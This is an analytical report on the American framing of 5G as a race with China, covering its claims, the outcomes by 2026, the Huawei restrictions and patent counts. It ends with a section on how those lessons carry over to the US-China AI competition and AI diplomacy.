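The Sacramento figure comes from *The 5G Ecosystem* (Medin and Louie, 2019), a report that the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, released nine days before Trump spoke. Medin and Louie concluded that the United States was unlikely to lead in 5G because it was using the wrong frequencies. Most other countries were building mid-band networks, while American companies were concentrating on high bands, largely because federal agencies, especially the Pentagon, occupied much of the mid-band.

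Google had compared the two options for the board by modelling 5G equipment on 72,735 existing masts and rooftops.

| Share of Americans covered | High band (28 GHz) | Mid-band (3.4 GHz) |
|---|---|---|
| At 100 megabits per second | 11.6% | 57.4% |
| At 1 gigabit per second | 3.9% | 21.2% |

High-band networks would need about 13 million base stations on utility poles, costing $400 billion, to reach 72 per cent of the population at the lower speed. The industry planned to invest $275 billion in 5G altogether, and Pai expected the country to need about 800,000 new sites by 2025.

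*A post-Western wireless ecosystem* (Bloom, 2019) pointed out that one of the report's two authors was a Google vice-president and the other worked for a venture capital firm with links to the intelligence services. These ties are a reason to check Google's comparison of high-band and mid-band spectrum, but its assumptions favoured the high band. It assumed 425 MHz of spectrum for the high band and 250 MHz for the mid-band, and left out people and vehicles, which would have blocked high-band signals further.

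Medin and Louie thought a country would win the 5G race by getting others to use the same frequencies and equipment as it did. They expected the winner to gain hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue over a decade, along with many jobs. Manufacturers design for the largest market, so a country with unusual frequencies might have fewer suppliers and higher prices. Medin and Louie therefore mainly asked the Pentagon to share some of its spectrum. Moving existing users out of a band typically took about ten years, and even sharing had taken more than five.

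This part of the argument had some effect. In August 2020 the White House (2020) announced that it would make more mid-band spectrum available for commercial 5G. The Pentagon had agreed to share frequencies it used for radar, according to Next TV's *Pai Accelerates FAST 5G Plan, Cable Rule Changes*. Pai later said in an FCC speech that the agency had made the most progress on mid-band, which was attractive "largely because of physics".

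Medin and Louie were less careful with their figures on China. They wrote that China had about 350,000 5G-capable base stations, nearly ten times as many as the United States. Seven months later, in November 2019, Chinese industry minister Miao Wei said that China had 113,000 in service, according to Caixin Global (2019). The larger figure may have included equipment that companies could upgrade later, but many readers would have taken it as a count of working 5G stations.

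### Four meanings of winning

These documents contain four different claims about what it meant to win, and speakers often moved between them without saying so.

| Claim | What it means to be ahead | Why it is a separate question |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | More people can use 5G sooner | A country can buy all the equipment abroad |
| Equipment sales | A country's firms sell more base stations and phones | Firms can sell abroad even if their home country builds slowly |
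| Standards and patents | Other countries' products rely on a country's inventions or preferred frequencies | The owner of a patent can earn money from networks anywhere |
| Security | A hostile government cannot use a supplier to spy on or disrupt the network | Excluding a supplier can make a network slower or dearer to build |

The United States had a reasonable chance of deploying 5G early, but no American company made the main radio equipment. The leaked National Security Council memo listed only Nokia, Ericsson, Samsung and the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE as suppliers. Every new American base station would add to a foreign company's sales. American firms were stronger in other parts of the business, such as Qualcomm's phone chips.

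Medin and Louie linked all four claims in a sequence. They expected China to build mid-band networks first, its companies to sell more equipment as a result, other countries to adopt Chinese specifications, and American forces abroad to use insecure networks. Each step is possible, but none follows automatically from the one before. South Korea could open a national network early without setting the rules for everyone else, and Huawei was already selling equipment in Europe before China had a commercial 5G network. Medin and Louie also wrote of the country that "owns 5G", which makes little sense for a standard that companies from many countries write together.

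### The military potential

The leaked memo's military argument began with a shortage of data capacity. It said that the F-35 fighter collected more information than existing networks could carry, and that F-35s and F-22s needed special equipment to exchange data. A ground network in American cities would do little for an aircraft over the Pacific, so the memo proposed adding satellites and equipment carried by airliners, which would have made the three-year deadline even harder to meet. The memo also contained a passage about an AI arms race, although Axios could not see how this related to a mobile network.

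Medin and Louie expected 5G to connect the armed forces' separate networks and give commanders a shared picture of the battlefield. They thought it might also help with hypersonic weapons, defences against them and the communications that control nuclear forces. The National Academies' *The Transformational Impact of 5G* (2019) described more ordinary Pentagon interests, including virtual-reality training, ports and manufacturing. The more modest of these forecasts resemble the early military uses of electricity, which improved many routine tasks but did not produce a war-winning weapon.

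Medin and Louie made a stronger case about the danger of relying on networks built by others. American forces abroad often use local networks, which could still contain Chinese equipment even if the United States banned it at home. They therefore advised the Pentagon to prepare for a "post-Western" market and adopt "zero-trust" security, in which a network keeps checking its users and devices instead of trusting everyone connected to it. They also proposed a tariff of perhaps 75 per cent on goods from any country whose products had hidden access or serious security flaws.

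A Defense Science Board task force that met between November 2018 and March 2019 recommended that the Pentagon adopt 5G faster and protect its systems against supply chain weaknesses, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Science board pushes DOD to adopt '5G first' policy*. Such protection makes sense whoever leads in 5G.

### Whether 4G created the app industry

Nearly everyone who called 5G a race cited 4G as proof that being early was an advantage. They said American companies were the first to build large 4G networks, which gave app developers a big home market before they expanded abroad. Pai noted that the United States had less than 5 per cent of the world's population but, for a time, most of the subscribers to LTE, the main 4G standard. He said it was "no accident" that the app economy began there.

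In October 2018, the White House's *America Will Win the Global Race to 5G* said that American leadership in 4G had added $100 billion to GDP in 2016 alone. Deloitte's *5G* said that the first countries to adopt 5G could keep an advantage for more than a decade.

CTIA had commissioned its research on 4G from the consultancy Recon Analytics, which published a later version of the calculation in *The 4G Decade* (2020). The mobile industry and the companies that depended on it contributed $195.5 billion to American GDP in 2011. If the trend of the 3G years had continued, they would have contributed $441.8 billion in 2019, but they contributed $690.5 billion. Recon Analytics attributed the extra $248.7 billion to American leadership in 4G and the devices, advertising and apps that came with it.

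This method attributes to 4G all growth above the earlier trend, including growth caused by better phones and the expansion of online advertising. The result also depends heavily on the assumed trend of about 10.7 per cent a year. If the industry would have grown by 13 per cent a year anyway, the gain falls to about $171 billion, almost a third less. Most importantly, the calculation does not measure what the United States gained from having 4G before other countries, which would require a comparison with countries that adopted it later.

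The dates also fit the claim poorly. Apple released the iPhone in 2007 and opened its App Store in 2008, before the United States had large 4G networks. Google, Amazon and Facebook were also established companies by then. Medin and Louie acknowledged that Finland had a comprehensive LTE network before the United States did, but this did not save the phone business of Nokia, a Finnish company. However, Finland is a small market, so its experience does not rule out a benefit to a large market from building a network early.

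The advocates disagreed about who had led in 3G. CTIA and Medin and Louie named Japan, while the leaked memo named Europe. BCG, another consultancy, also thought Japan had led at first. CTIA used Japan as a warning about losing the lead, but Japan's experience equally suggests that being early in one generation does not secure the lead in the next.

Medin and Louie's own figures show that China, a laggard in 4G, gained considerable ground during the years of supposed American dominance. Between 2009 and 2018, Huawei's revenue rose from about $28 billion to $107 billion, and Chinese companies' share of the world phone market grew from under 6 per cent to over 30 per cent. By 2018, four of the ten largest internet companies by revenue were Chinese, compared with none in 2009. Early 4G networks probably helped American developers test their products, but the United States also already had the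 leading software companies.

### Critics and the problem of suppliers

Carlos Gutierrez, a former American commerce secretary, said in March 2019 that the competition was between companies, not nations, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China IT Minister*. BCG objected that counts of subscribers and masts were partial and often misleading, because the point of 5G was how people would use it.

The economic case for this view is strong. Several companies were willing to sell 5G equipment almost anywhere, so a country did not need its own manufacturer to benefit. A new network in Shanghai does not harm a phone user in Chicago, and may help by lowering equipment prices. Countries that make the equipment earn more from 5G, but the United States had largely left that business before 5G arrived.

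Security is a better reason to care who makes the equipment, because the buyer of a network still depends on the seller after the sale. Medin and Louie explained that a supplier's staff often maintain the network, install new software and sometimes run the whole system. A base station that passes inspection can become unsafe after an update. Equipment from different suppliers may also work poorly together, so an operator that stops trusting a supplier may have to rebuild most of its network. A 2017 Chinese law allows the intelligence services to demand help from companies.

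Robert Spalding, a retired Air Force general who had left the National Security Council after the uproar over the government-built network, warned in much stronger terms that Chinese dominance of 5G would enable Beijing to cause mayhem and conduct mass surveillance. Fortune reported on his memo in *‘Mayhem and Mass Surveillance’ Ahead if China Dominates 5G Networks* (2019).

By early 2019 Germany had refused to ban Huawei and Britain seemed likely to do the same, because both governments believed their security agencies could manage the risk. Medin and Louie's main examples of hidden access were phones and security cameras, not 5G networks. They admitted they could only speculate about whether Chinese agencies had meant such flaws to spread abroad, and noted that badly written software was a problem with every country's suppliers.

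Dependence on a supplier is a real security problem even if those doubts are justified, because a government cannot easily check every future update or change supplier in a crisis. But deploying 5G first does not solve this problem, since a country could be first with a network built entirely from Huawei equipment, or deploy later and use none.

### How Chinese officials described 5G

Chinese officials speaking to foreigners talked more about cooperation. In March 2019 Miao Wei said the most important things for 5G were "open collaboration, and a single standard for the world". In June, as China prepared to issue its first commercial licences, he invited foreign companies to help build its networks, according to China Daily.

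Miao's ministry also announced that month that China had established an edge in 5G, as Ma (2019) reported in *China to issue 5G licenses soon*. In a November speech, Miao gave a target for base stations and criticised countries for excluding companies over "ungrounded" security concerns. He also called for an international system for recognising 5G patents.

This talk of openness suited China, whose companies were already selling equipment around the world. A single standard and open markets would help Huawei, and wider recognition of patents could bring Chinese companies more income. In the leaked memo, American officials countered this talk by alleging that China reserved up to 70 per cent of its own mobile equipment market for Huawei and ZTE and had given Huawei an estimated $100 billion line of credit for foreign deals. Both governments therefore described 5G in ways that suited their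 own companies, although Chinese officials had less reason to call it a race while Huawei was doing well.

### From 5G to 6G

At the event in April 2019, Trump joked that he would one day be talking to the same people about "number 6". By 2024 the security argument also covered 6G. Keith Krach, a former State Department official, and Brendan Carr, then an FCC commissioner, published an article warning that no defence system could protect America if China dominated 5G and 6G. SCSP (2025), an American technology think tank, cited the article in a memo on networks.

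In the White House memorandum *Winning the 6G Race*, dated 19 December 2025 (Office of the Federal Register, 2025), Trump declared it American policy to "lead the world in 6G development". He linked 6G to national security and prosperity, and to AI, robotics and implantable devices. The memorandum does not name a rival or compare countries' networks. Companies had not yet agreed on a 6G standard, so there were no 6G networks.

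Trump's policy requests were similar to earlier ones, but he put more emphasis on agreement with other countries. He ordered officials to study how to move government users out of the frequencies between 7.125 and 7.4 GHz and to report within a year. He also told diplomats to gather support for the American position at an international radio conference in 2027. Choosing frequencies that other countries will also use would avoid the problem Medin and Louie saw in high-band 5G.

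The industry responded within days. WIA (2025), which represents companies that build wireless infrastructure, praised the president for acting "to win the 6G race" and welcomed the new spectrum. Johnson (2025), in *AT&T’s Statement on Winning the 6G Race Presidential Memorandum*, said that mobile companies would need more large blocks of mid-band spectrum. The FCC has since forecast that a plan to free more mid-band spectrum would generate at least $422 billion of GDP and 2.4 million jobs. Like Accenture's figures for 5G, these are estimates of what Americans would gain from better networks, whether or not another country builds them first.

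In July 2026 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency invited trusted governments to join a "Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security" (NTIA, 2026). The United States still intended to lead in 6G, but it was now asking other countries to help with the planning.

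## What happened in 5G

By the end of 2025, more than half of the world's population had 5G coverage, and 5G had spread faster than any earlier mobile generation. Enough networks, speed tests and company accounts now exist to check the promises that American officials and companies made in 2018 and 2019. These records show what companies built and sold, but not what would have happened if a country had built later or chosen other suppliers. Many of them come from the mobile industry or from firms that sell data to it.

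### Coverage, speed and use

The main contenders now differ less in 5G coverage than the talk of a race suggested. The European Commission's *Digital Decade 2026* (2026) put basic 5G coverage in the EU at 96.8 per cent of households. South Korea and China had higher coverage, and the United States matched or slightly exceeded the EU average. Europe looks weaker in the main mid-band frequencies, which reach only 74.8 per cent of EU households.

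China is far ahead in the number of 5G base stations. It had 113,000 in service in November 2019 and 5.009 million at the end of April 2026, according to Seetao's *5.009 million 5G base stations in China* (2026). It does not lead relative to population. China had 34.4 base stations per 10,000 people at the end of 2025, according to official figures in APP's *China’s 5G base stations top 4.83 million by end of 2025*. *The State of 5G 2026* (Amaya and Bahia, 2026), a report for the mobile operators' association GSMA, gives an average of 46 for a group of rich Asia-Pacific markets that includes South Korea. A higher count does not always mean a better network, since high-band networks need more base stations.

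The United Arab Emirates, rather than any of the four, leads on speed. Its median download speed is 1.24 gigabits per second on its most advanced networks, compared with 142 megabits in Britain, according to Ookla speed-test figures reported by ISPreview. T-Mobile won Ookla's award for the best American 5G network in the first half of 2026 with a median of 314 megabits, according to *Highlights from Ookla’s U.S. Speedtest Connectivity Report* on the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. The several gigabits sought in the leaked National Security Council document of 2018 referred to what a network could offer, whereas these medians measure what people got on their own phones.

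Most early 5G networks relied on a 4G core, the central equipment that manages connections and routes data. A standalone network has its own 5G core, so an operator can, for example, reserve part of the network for a factory. The European Commission's report counts standalone base stations as a share of all mobile base stations. The share is 36.2 per cent in the United States, 34.8 per cent in China, 26.2 per cent in South Korea and 20.9 per cent in the EU. Only about 38 per cent of China's base stations are 5G, so roughly nine in ten of its 5G stations must be standalone.

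China is much further ahead in using standalone 5G networks. They carried 80.9 per cent of Ookla's 5G speed tests there, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Dell’Oro*, compared with 31.6 per cent in the United States and 2.8 per cent in Europe, as ISPreview reported. How much users gain is less clear. Downloads on standalone networks were 52 per cent faster worldwide, but mostly because those networks had more spectrum and lighter traffic.

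The figures on industrial use conflict. Amaya and Bahia credit China with more than 4,000 factories connected by 5G. According to some reports, it also has over 40,000 private networks, each serving a single organisation such as a port or a mine. *Private Mobile Networks June 2026* (2026), by GSA, an association of equipment suppliers, excludes many of these networks because they probably run on public ones. GSA counted 2,003 organisations worldwide with private 4G or 5G networks worth more than €100,000, and the United States, Germany and Britain had the most. But about three-quarters of the entries came from members of a GSA working group that includes Ericsson and Nokia but not Huawei or ZTE, so the list probably misses much Chinese activity.

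Many of the 5G projects are also still trials. *Private LTE/5G network deployments* (Kasujee, 2026) found that 5G accounted for 68 per cent of publicly known private networks, but only 56 per cent excluding trials.

| Measure | Leader among the four | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Household coverage | South Korea | A small, densely populated country is easier to cover |
| Number of base stations | China | It has the most people to serve |
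| Standalone share of all base stations | United States | China still has many 4G stations, which lower its share |
| Standalone share of speed tests | China | Nearly all its 5G stations are standalone |
| Private networks on GSA's list | United States | The list leaves out networks that share public equipment |

Amaya and Bahia gave each of 46 markets a single score for 5G infrastructure, prices and use. Kuwait, which had hardly figured in the American debate, came first with 76. Finland scored 72, China 70, and the United States and South Korea 69 each. A slightly different weighting could reverse China's one-point lead over the United States and South Korea.

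### Jobs, growth and revenue

Pai and Trump had promised 3 million jobs and $500 billion of output. National statistics have no category for jobs created by 5G, and some of the people who installed it would otherwise have been improving 4G. Industry estimates usually cover more than 5G. GSMA's *The Mobile Economy China 2026* (2026) attributes $1.5 trillion of China's output in 2025, or 7.2 per cent of GDP, to mobile technology, but this includes everything older networks already made possible.

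Operators' revenue has been disappointing since 5G began. Amaya and Bahia found that recurring revenue had stayed roughly flat in most markets and had fallen slightly in parts of Europe, while mobile data traffic grew by more than 150 per cent between 2020 and 2025. Customers therefore got much more data for about the same money, a benefit that company accounts do not show.

The United States did better than most countries because operators used 5G to sell home internet. The country had more than 15 million 5G home connections by the end of 2025, and Verizon earned $2.1 billion from them in 2024. Some of these customers would have paid a cable company instead, so the national gain was smaller than the new revenue.

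China is the other main exception, but the figures for its growth differ widely. Amaya and Bahia put the growth of mobile operators' recurring revenue at about 8 per cent a year since 5G began, whereas official figures show the whole telecommunications sector growing by only 0.7 per cent in 2025. The official figure covers a single year and includes fixed lines, so both may be correct. Even so, the higher figure is an uncertain guide to future growth.

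Operators also had to pay for spectrum. American companies bid about $81 billion for mid-band licences in an auction that ended in early 2021, and Verizon's share was about $45 billion. To earn 6 per cent a year on that amount, Verizon would need $2.7 billion in annual profit, which is more than its home internet revenue in 2024. But the licences also helped Verizon keep mobile customers and avoid building more masts. A sound estimate of the return would require knowing what Verizon would have earned without the licences, which its accounts cannot show.

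The boom was short for equipment makers. Worldwide sales of radio network equipment fell from about $45 billion in 2022 to $35 billion in 2024, according to Omdia figures in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Omdia on resurgence of Huawei*. Sales were flat in 2025 and have since recovered a little. *Best RAN growth in five years, but 5G outlook remains flat* (Blackman, 2026) reported the strongest growth in five years but little prospect of more. A company with a third of a $35 billion market would take in about $120 billion in revenue over ten years, well short of the hundreds of billions that Medin and Louie had expected, though they may have been counting phones and services too.

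The benefit of being first is even harder to measure. South Korea and the United States opened commercial 5G networks in April 2019 and China followed that November, a few months before the pandemic disrupted all three economies. The gap was so short, and so much else changed, that comparing these countries cannot give a sound estimate of how an early start affected growth.

### Who sells the equipment

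Pascal (2025), in *Market Landscape*, an Omdia report, gives each company's share of radio equipment revenue in 2024.

| Company | Home country | Share worldwide | Share outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | China | 34.2% | 20.9% |
| Ericsson | Sweden | 25.7% | 36.0% |
| Nokia | Finland | 17.6% | 24.7% |
| ZTE | China | 11.4% | 2.9% |
| Samsung | South Korea | 4.8% | 6.9% |

Huawei leads largely because of its home market. Pascal's figures imply that China provided more than half of Huawei's radio revenue. Foreign suppliers have little access to that market, and Nokia's and Ericsson's sales there have collapsed, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *China’s telecom industry rapid growth in 2025 eludes Nokia and Ericsson* (2026).

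But Huawei is also recovering abroad. TelecomTV's *RAN market stabilises at $35bn* reported that it overtook Nokia outside China in 2025. It ranked first in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, and Asia and Oceania, and was still third in Europe. Medin and Louie were partly right about a "post-Western" market. American forces in many regions must expect to find Chinese equipment in local networks, but two European companies still sold most of the equipment outside China in 2024.

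The five largest makers of network equipment, none of them American, held 96 per cent of the market in the first half of 2026 (Shabeer, 2026, *Ericsson vs Nokia vs Huawei vs Samsung vs ZTE*). The main alternatives to Huawei are therefore European, although Europe trails in standalone 5G. The United States built advanced networks with other countries' equipment.

### Why counting patents misleads

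A patent is essential to 5G if nobody can follow the standard without using the invention. Companies tell the European standards body ETSI which of their patents they think may be essential, and ETSI does not check whether they are. Patents filed in different countries for the same invention form a patent family. By April 2025 companies had declared about 137,500 families, up from about 18,500 in 2019, according to PA Consulting's *5G Standard Essential Patents Transparency* (2025).

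Huawei has the most granted patents on the list, but PA Consulting's engineers found that fewer than half of the declared patents were really essential, and that the proportion varied widely between companies. A larger portfolio can therefore contain fewer essential patents, though newspapers often treat patent counts as a ranking of countries. For example, if one company declares 10,000 patents and 15 per cent are essential, it has 1,500 essential patents. If another declares 4,000 and 40 per cent are essential, it has 1,600.

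Companies have good reasons to declare too many patents essential to a standard. They often have to decide before either the patent or the standard is final, and courts may refuse to enforce a patent that its owner declared late. Negotiators also count patents when they set royalties. An English court called this a "perverse incentive" to declare as many as possible, in a judgment quoted in *A Critical Review of 5G SEP Studies*.

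Examiners in a pilot project described by Baron and Pohlmann spent eight hours checking each patent. At that rate, checking all the declared families would take about 600 working years. Researchers therefore check samples or predict which patents are essential from their other features, and their results disagree. In 2020 the law firm Bird & Bird used evidence from the English High Court to adjust for the share of each company's patents that was essential. Its *5G patent leadership by country* ranked companies from the European Union first, ahead of those from China.

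The leader changes with the measure. LexisNexis' *Who Is Leading the 5G Patent Race?* (2026) ranks Huawei first in granted patents and in technical proposals to the standards body. The American company Qualcomm ranks first on an index based on how often later patents cite a company's patents and how many countries those patents cover. LexisNexis and PA Consulting sell patent data, so they have a commercial interest in convincing readers that the free ETSI list is unreliable. Their criticism is still sound, because the companies on the list decide for themselves what to declare.

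### The restrictions on Huawei and ZTE

In August 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment, and later from dealing with contractors that used it. ZTE had already suffered a worse setback in April, when the Commerce Department cut it off from American suppliers for breaking a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks, and recovered because the department lifted the ban in July in return for a $1 billion fine and new management.

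In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which meant that American companies needed a licence to sell to it. Huawei could still design its own chips and have them made in Taiwan. In May 2020 the department extended its rules to foreign factories that used American technology to make chips Huawei had designed. Practically every advanced chip factory used American technology. Another rule that August restricted Huawei's access to chips designed by other companies.

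Some allies acted before these rules and others because of them. Australia kept Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G networks in August 2018. The United States failed to persuade Britain that Huawei's existing equipment was too dangerous, and in January 2020 Britain gave the company a limited role. Britain reversed that decision in July and told operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. Its security officials had concluded that the new American chip rule would force Huawei to build future equipment with unfamiliar components that they could not vouch for.

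Sweden excluded the Chinese suppliers in 2020, and Canada did so in 2022. In 2024 Germany reached a compromise with its operators. The operators would remove Chinese equipment from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026 and replace Chinese management software elsewhere by 2029, but could keep the antennas.

Removing equipment that American companies already owned was slow and expensive. In a law signed in March 2020, Congress ordered a programme to pay for the removal, and eligible companies' approved costs came to $4.98 billion. Congress provided only $1.9 billion at first and did not authorise the remaining $3.08 billion until December 2024. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) also attributes the delays to shortages of labour and equipment.

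Most of the companies had until 8 May 2026 to finish. By mid-June they had certified that they had removed everything in 53 of the 126 main projects, and the FCC had given most of the rest more time. Progress had sped up, since only 13 projects were complete six months earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The FCC had approved about $1.49 billion in claims by the end of May.

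These 126 projects belong to companies that each had no more than two million customers when they applied. Replacing Chinese equipment has been difficult even in networks this small, which supports Medin and Louie's warning that an operator cannot quickly change a supplier it no longer trusts.

### What happened to Huawei

The chip rules badly damaged Huawei's phone business. The company shipped about 240 million phones in 2019, but in 2024 it probably shipped a little over 45 million, according to Fidelity's *After years of survival, China's Huawei returns to revenue peak*. Part of the fall came from selling its cheaper brand, Honor, in 2020, although Huawei sold Honor because the restrictions threatened its supply of parts. Huawei regained first place in the Chinese phone market in 2025, as eNCA's *Huawei reports slowing revenue growth in 2025* noted.

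Huawei's total revenue fell from a record 891 billion yuan in 2020 to about 637 billion in 2021, then recovered to 880.9 billion in 2025. Reuters reporters Pan and Chen gave the 2020 and 2025 figures. Before the sanctions took effect, Huawei had been growing by almost a fifth a year. If it had grown by only 5 per cent a year after 2020, its revenue in 2025 would have been about 1,137 billion yuan. Its actual revenue was more than a fifth below that, which counts against the view some people hold that the recovery proves the sanctions failed.

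Huawei's network business held up much better than its phone business. The company had stockpiled chips, and its base stations needed far fewer of them than its phones did. Base stations also run on mains power, so using an older, less efficient chip matters less than in a phone. The restrictions therefore did the most harm to Huawei's consumer business, which had little to do with the security of American networks.

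The controls also gave Huawei a strong reason to develop chips that Chinese factories could make. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which surprised many people in Washington. The chip was roughly two manufacturing generations behind the best in foreign phones, and in early 2025 the low proportion of usable chips was still limiting output. Manufacturing was harder to replace than design, as it had been under the Cold War controls on computers.

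Huawei spent 192.3 billion yuan on research in 2025, according to Huawei (2026). This was 21.8 per cent of its revenue, up from about 15 per cent in 2019. In the first half of 2026 the share rose to 25.9 per cent, while net profit fell by 36 per cent. Koubi's model predicts that a laggard will make more effort when it can no longer copy, and Huawei was in a similar position when it could no longer buy the technology it needed. But Huawei was designing chips long before the sanctions, and it now also invests heavily in AI and cars, so the restrictions cannot explain all of this spending.

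### Military use

In October 2020 the Pentagon announced $600 million for 5G trials at five bases. Two, in San Diego and Albany, Georgia, tested automated warehouses. Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State tried virtual-reality training, Hill Air Force Base in Utah studied how 5G could share frequencies with radar, and Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada worked on keeping command centres connected if an enemy attacked them.

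In 2022 the Pentagon paid for a private network at a naval air station on Whidbey Island, mainly for maintenance and running the base. In 2024 it published a strategy for building more private networks where commercial ones did not meet its needs. GSMA Intelligence's *Industry Checkpoint* (2026) lists the growing use of private networks in defence among the market's main developments.

These projects resemble the training, port and factory uses that the National Academies described in 2019. Only the trial at Nellis came close to the battlefield network that Medin and Louie had imagined. It was meant to test whether 5G could help, but a trial on a base cannot show that 5G would work against an enemy jamming the signal.

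Public records do not show how far any armed force relies on 5G in operations. More than 80 per cent of the military and defence networks in GSA's database are not public knowledge, and armies have reason to hide how they communicate. In one well-known wartime use of mobile networks, Ukraine attacked Russian airbases in June 2025 with drones that its operators reportedly controlled over Russia's own 4G networks. For that purpose, having network coverage mattered more than having the newest technology.

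### Which kind of winning mattered

Of the four meanings of winning, security had the largest lasting consequences. Security concerns led governments to exclude suppliers, cost American taxpayers and British operators billions, and nearly destroyed Huawei's phone business. Early deployment mattered much less, since rich countries ended up with similar coverage and few operators earned much more from it. Patents brought in money, but companies from several countries shared it, and they all followed the same standard.

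Equipment sales mattered mainly because they determined which companies a country had to trust. The United States could exclude Huawei without making its own base stations because Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung were willing to supply them. This option was fairly secure, but it depended on three foreign companies staying in a shrinking market.

This judgement about which issue had the greatest effect does not prove that the restrictions were worth their cost. An absence of incidents could mean that the restrictions prevented spying or sabotage, or that Huawei's equipment would never have caused serious harm. Countries that kept Huawei's equipment are an imperfect comparison, because a Chinese government planning for a war with the United States would have less reason to disrupt networks in Brazil.

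Mobile companies built nationwide 5G in the United States without the proposed government-built network. The network was therefore not necessary, but this does not show whether it would have been faster or cheaper. China's success does not settle the question either. China has several state-owned operators, which already had customers and engineers, and two of them agreed to share a 5G network. Under the American plan, the government would have had three years to create a new organisation and take spectrum from its existing users.

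## Which lessons have been drawn for AI, and how well they fit

Many American arguments about 5G have reappeared in the debate about AI, along with an older comparison to the atomic bomb. Critics of racing use the same history to argue for restraint. A lesson carries over only if AI shares the feature that made it true in the earlier case.

### From a second Manhattan Project to talks with China

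In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as highly skilled people. The label was loose, because the commission wanted the government to give long-term contracts to private AI and data-centre companies, which is closer to how NASA reached the Moon than to how the Army built the bomb. But the comparison caught on. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

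In July 2025 President Trump spoke at an event in Washington called "Winning the AI Race", and his administration published an action plan with almost the same title. The plan aimed to remove regulations, speed up data centre construction and sell American AI abroad. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon described military AI as a race that the faster side would win. It told officials that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully do what its developers intend.

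American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In May 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing and agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue, but they signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, the two countries set up the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", while the Chinese government kept using "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

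The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's official account had only one line on AI, about coordinating on security risks and keeping the technology under human control. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, called Bessent's version "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation". The leaders left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

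### Who is ahead

American officials regard the United States as the leader in AI. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that American companies needed to keep their technological lead, which he considered the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The size of that lead depends on how it is measured, and analysts have not agreed on a measure.

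Tests of public models do not fully measure the gap between the two countries' best models. American companies reportedly have more powerful models that they have not released, and the Chinese company Alibaba has kept its most powerful model closed, so the gap could be larger or smaller than the tests indicate. A lag in months also does not show how much more a leading model can do, since a three-month lag means a larger difference in capability when progress is fast.

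Bessent thought China was "probably many years behind" in making chips, although he was defending American chip controls at the time.

### Misjudging a rival

The missile gap is the usual warning against overestimating a rival. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that Americans may be making a similar mistake about China's aims. They find no clear sign in China's public statements or conduct that it is trying to be first to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They also don't see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a Chinese effort was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

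Chinese officials mostly talk about cooperation. After the May summit, a foreign ministry spokesman said the two leading AI powers needed to work together, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). An article from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, has said AI systems able to improve themselves will require international cooperation.

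This is weak evidence of what the Chinese government intends. Chinese officials also called for openness in 5G when it suited Huawei, and a country facing chip controls has an obvious reason to prefer cooperation. Some Chinese commentators also sounded competitive in July, saying that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026). Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI his company's primary objective, and Chinese companies can race without a government crash programme if American companies can.

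The belief in a missile gap lasted because American analysts could not see Soviet missile sites. Zhipu and other Chinese companies have released models, including Zhipu's GLM 5.3, that anyone can download and test, so a large error about these models is unlikely to last long. The lesson of the missile gap therefore fits hidden models and intentions much better than published models. Secrecy can also lead analysts to underestimate a rival. The Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme while publicly supporting a ban, so the lack of visible evidence that China is racing is reassuring but not conclusive.

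Governments may still disagree about who is ahead. Rendall and his co-authors point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. In a crisis, two governments could each believe that their AI gave them the advantage and expect to win a war.

### Chip controls and the effort to catch up

In Koubi's race model, a state that is behind works harder because it is already suffering from its position. Chinese commentators make a similar prediction about American chip controls. According to Asia Times, they generally agree that more restrictions will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

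The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China but licenses sales of a less advanced Nvidia chip, the H200. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry. This fits the prediction, since a country that cared only about catching up quickly would probably buy every chip it could. However, Chinese buyers may also be reluctant to depend on licences that Washington could withdraw.

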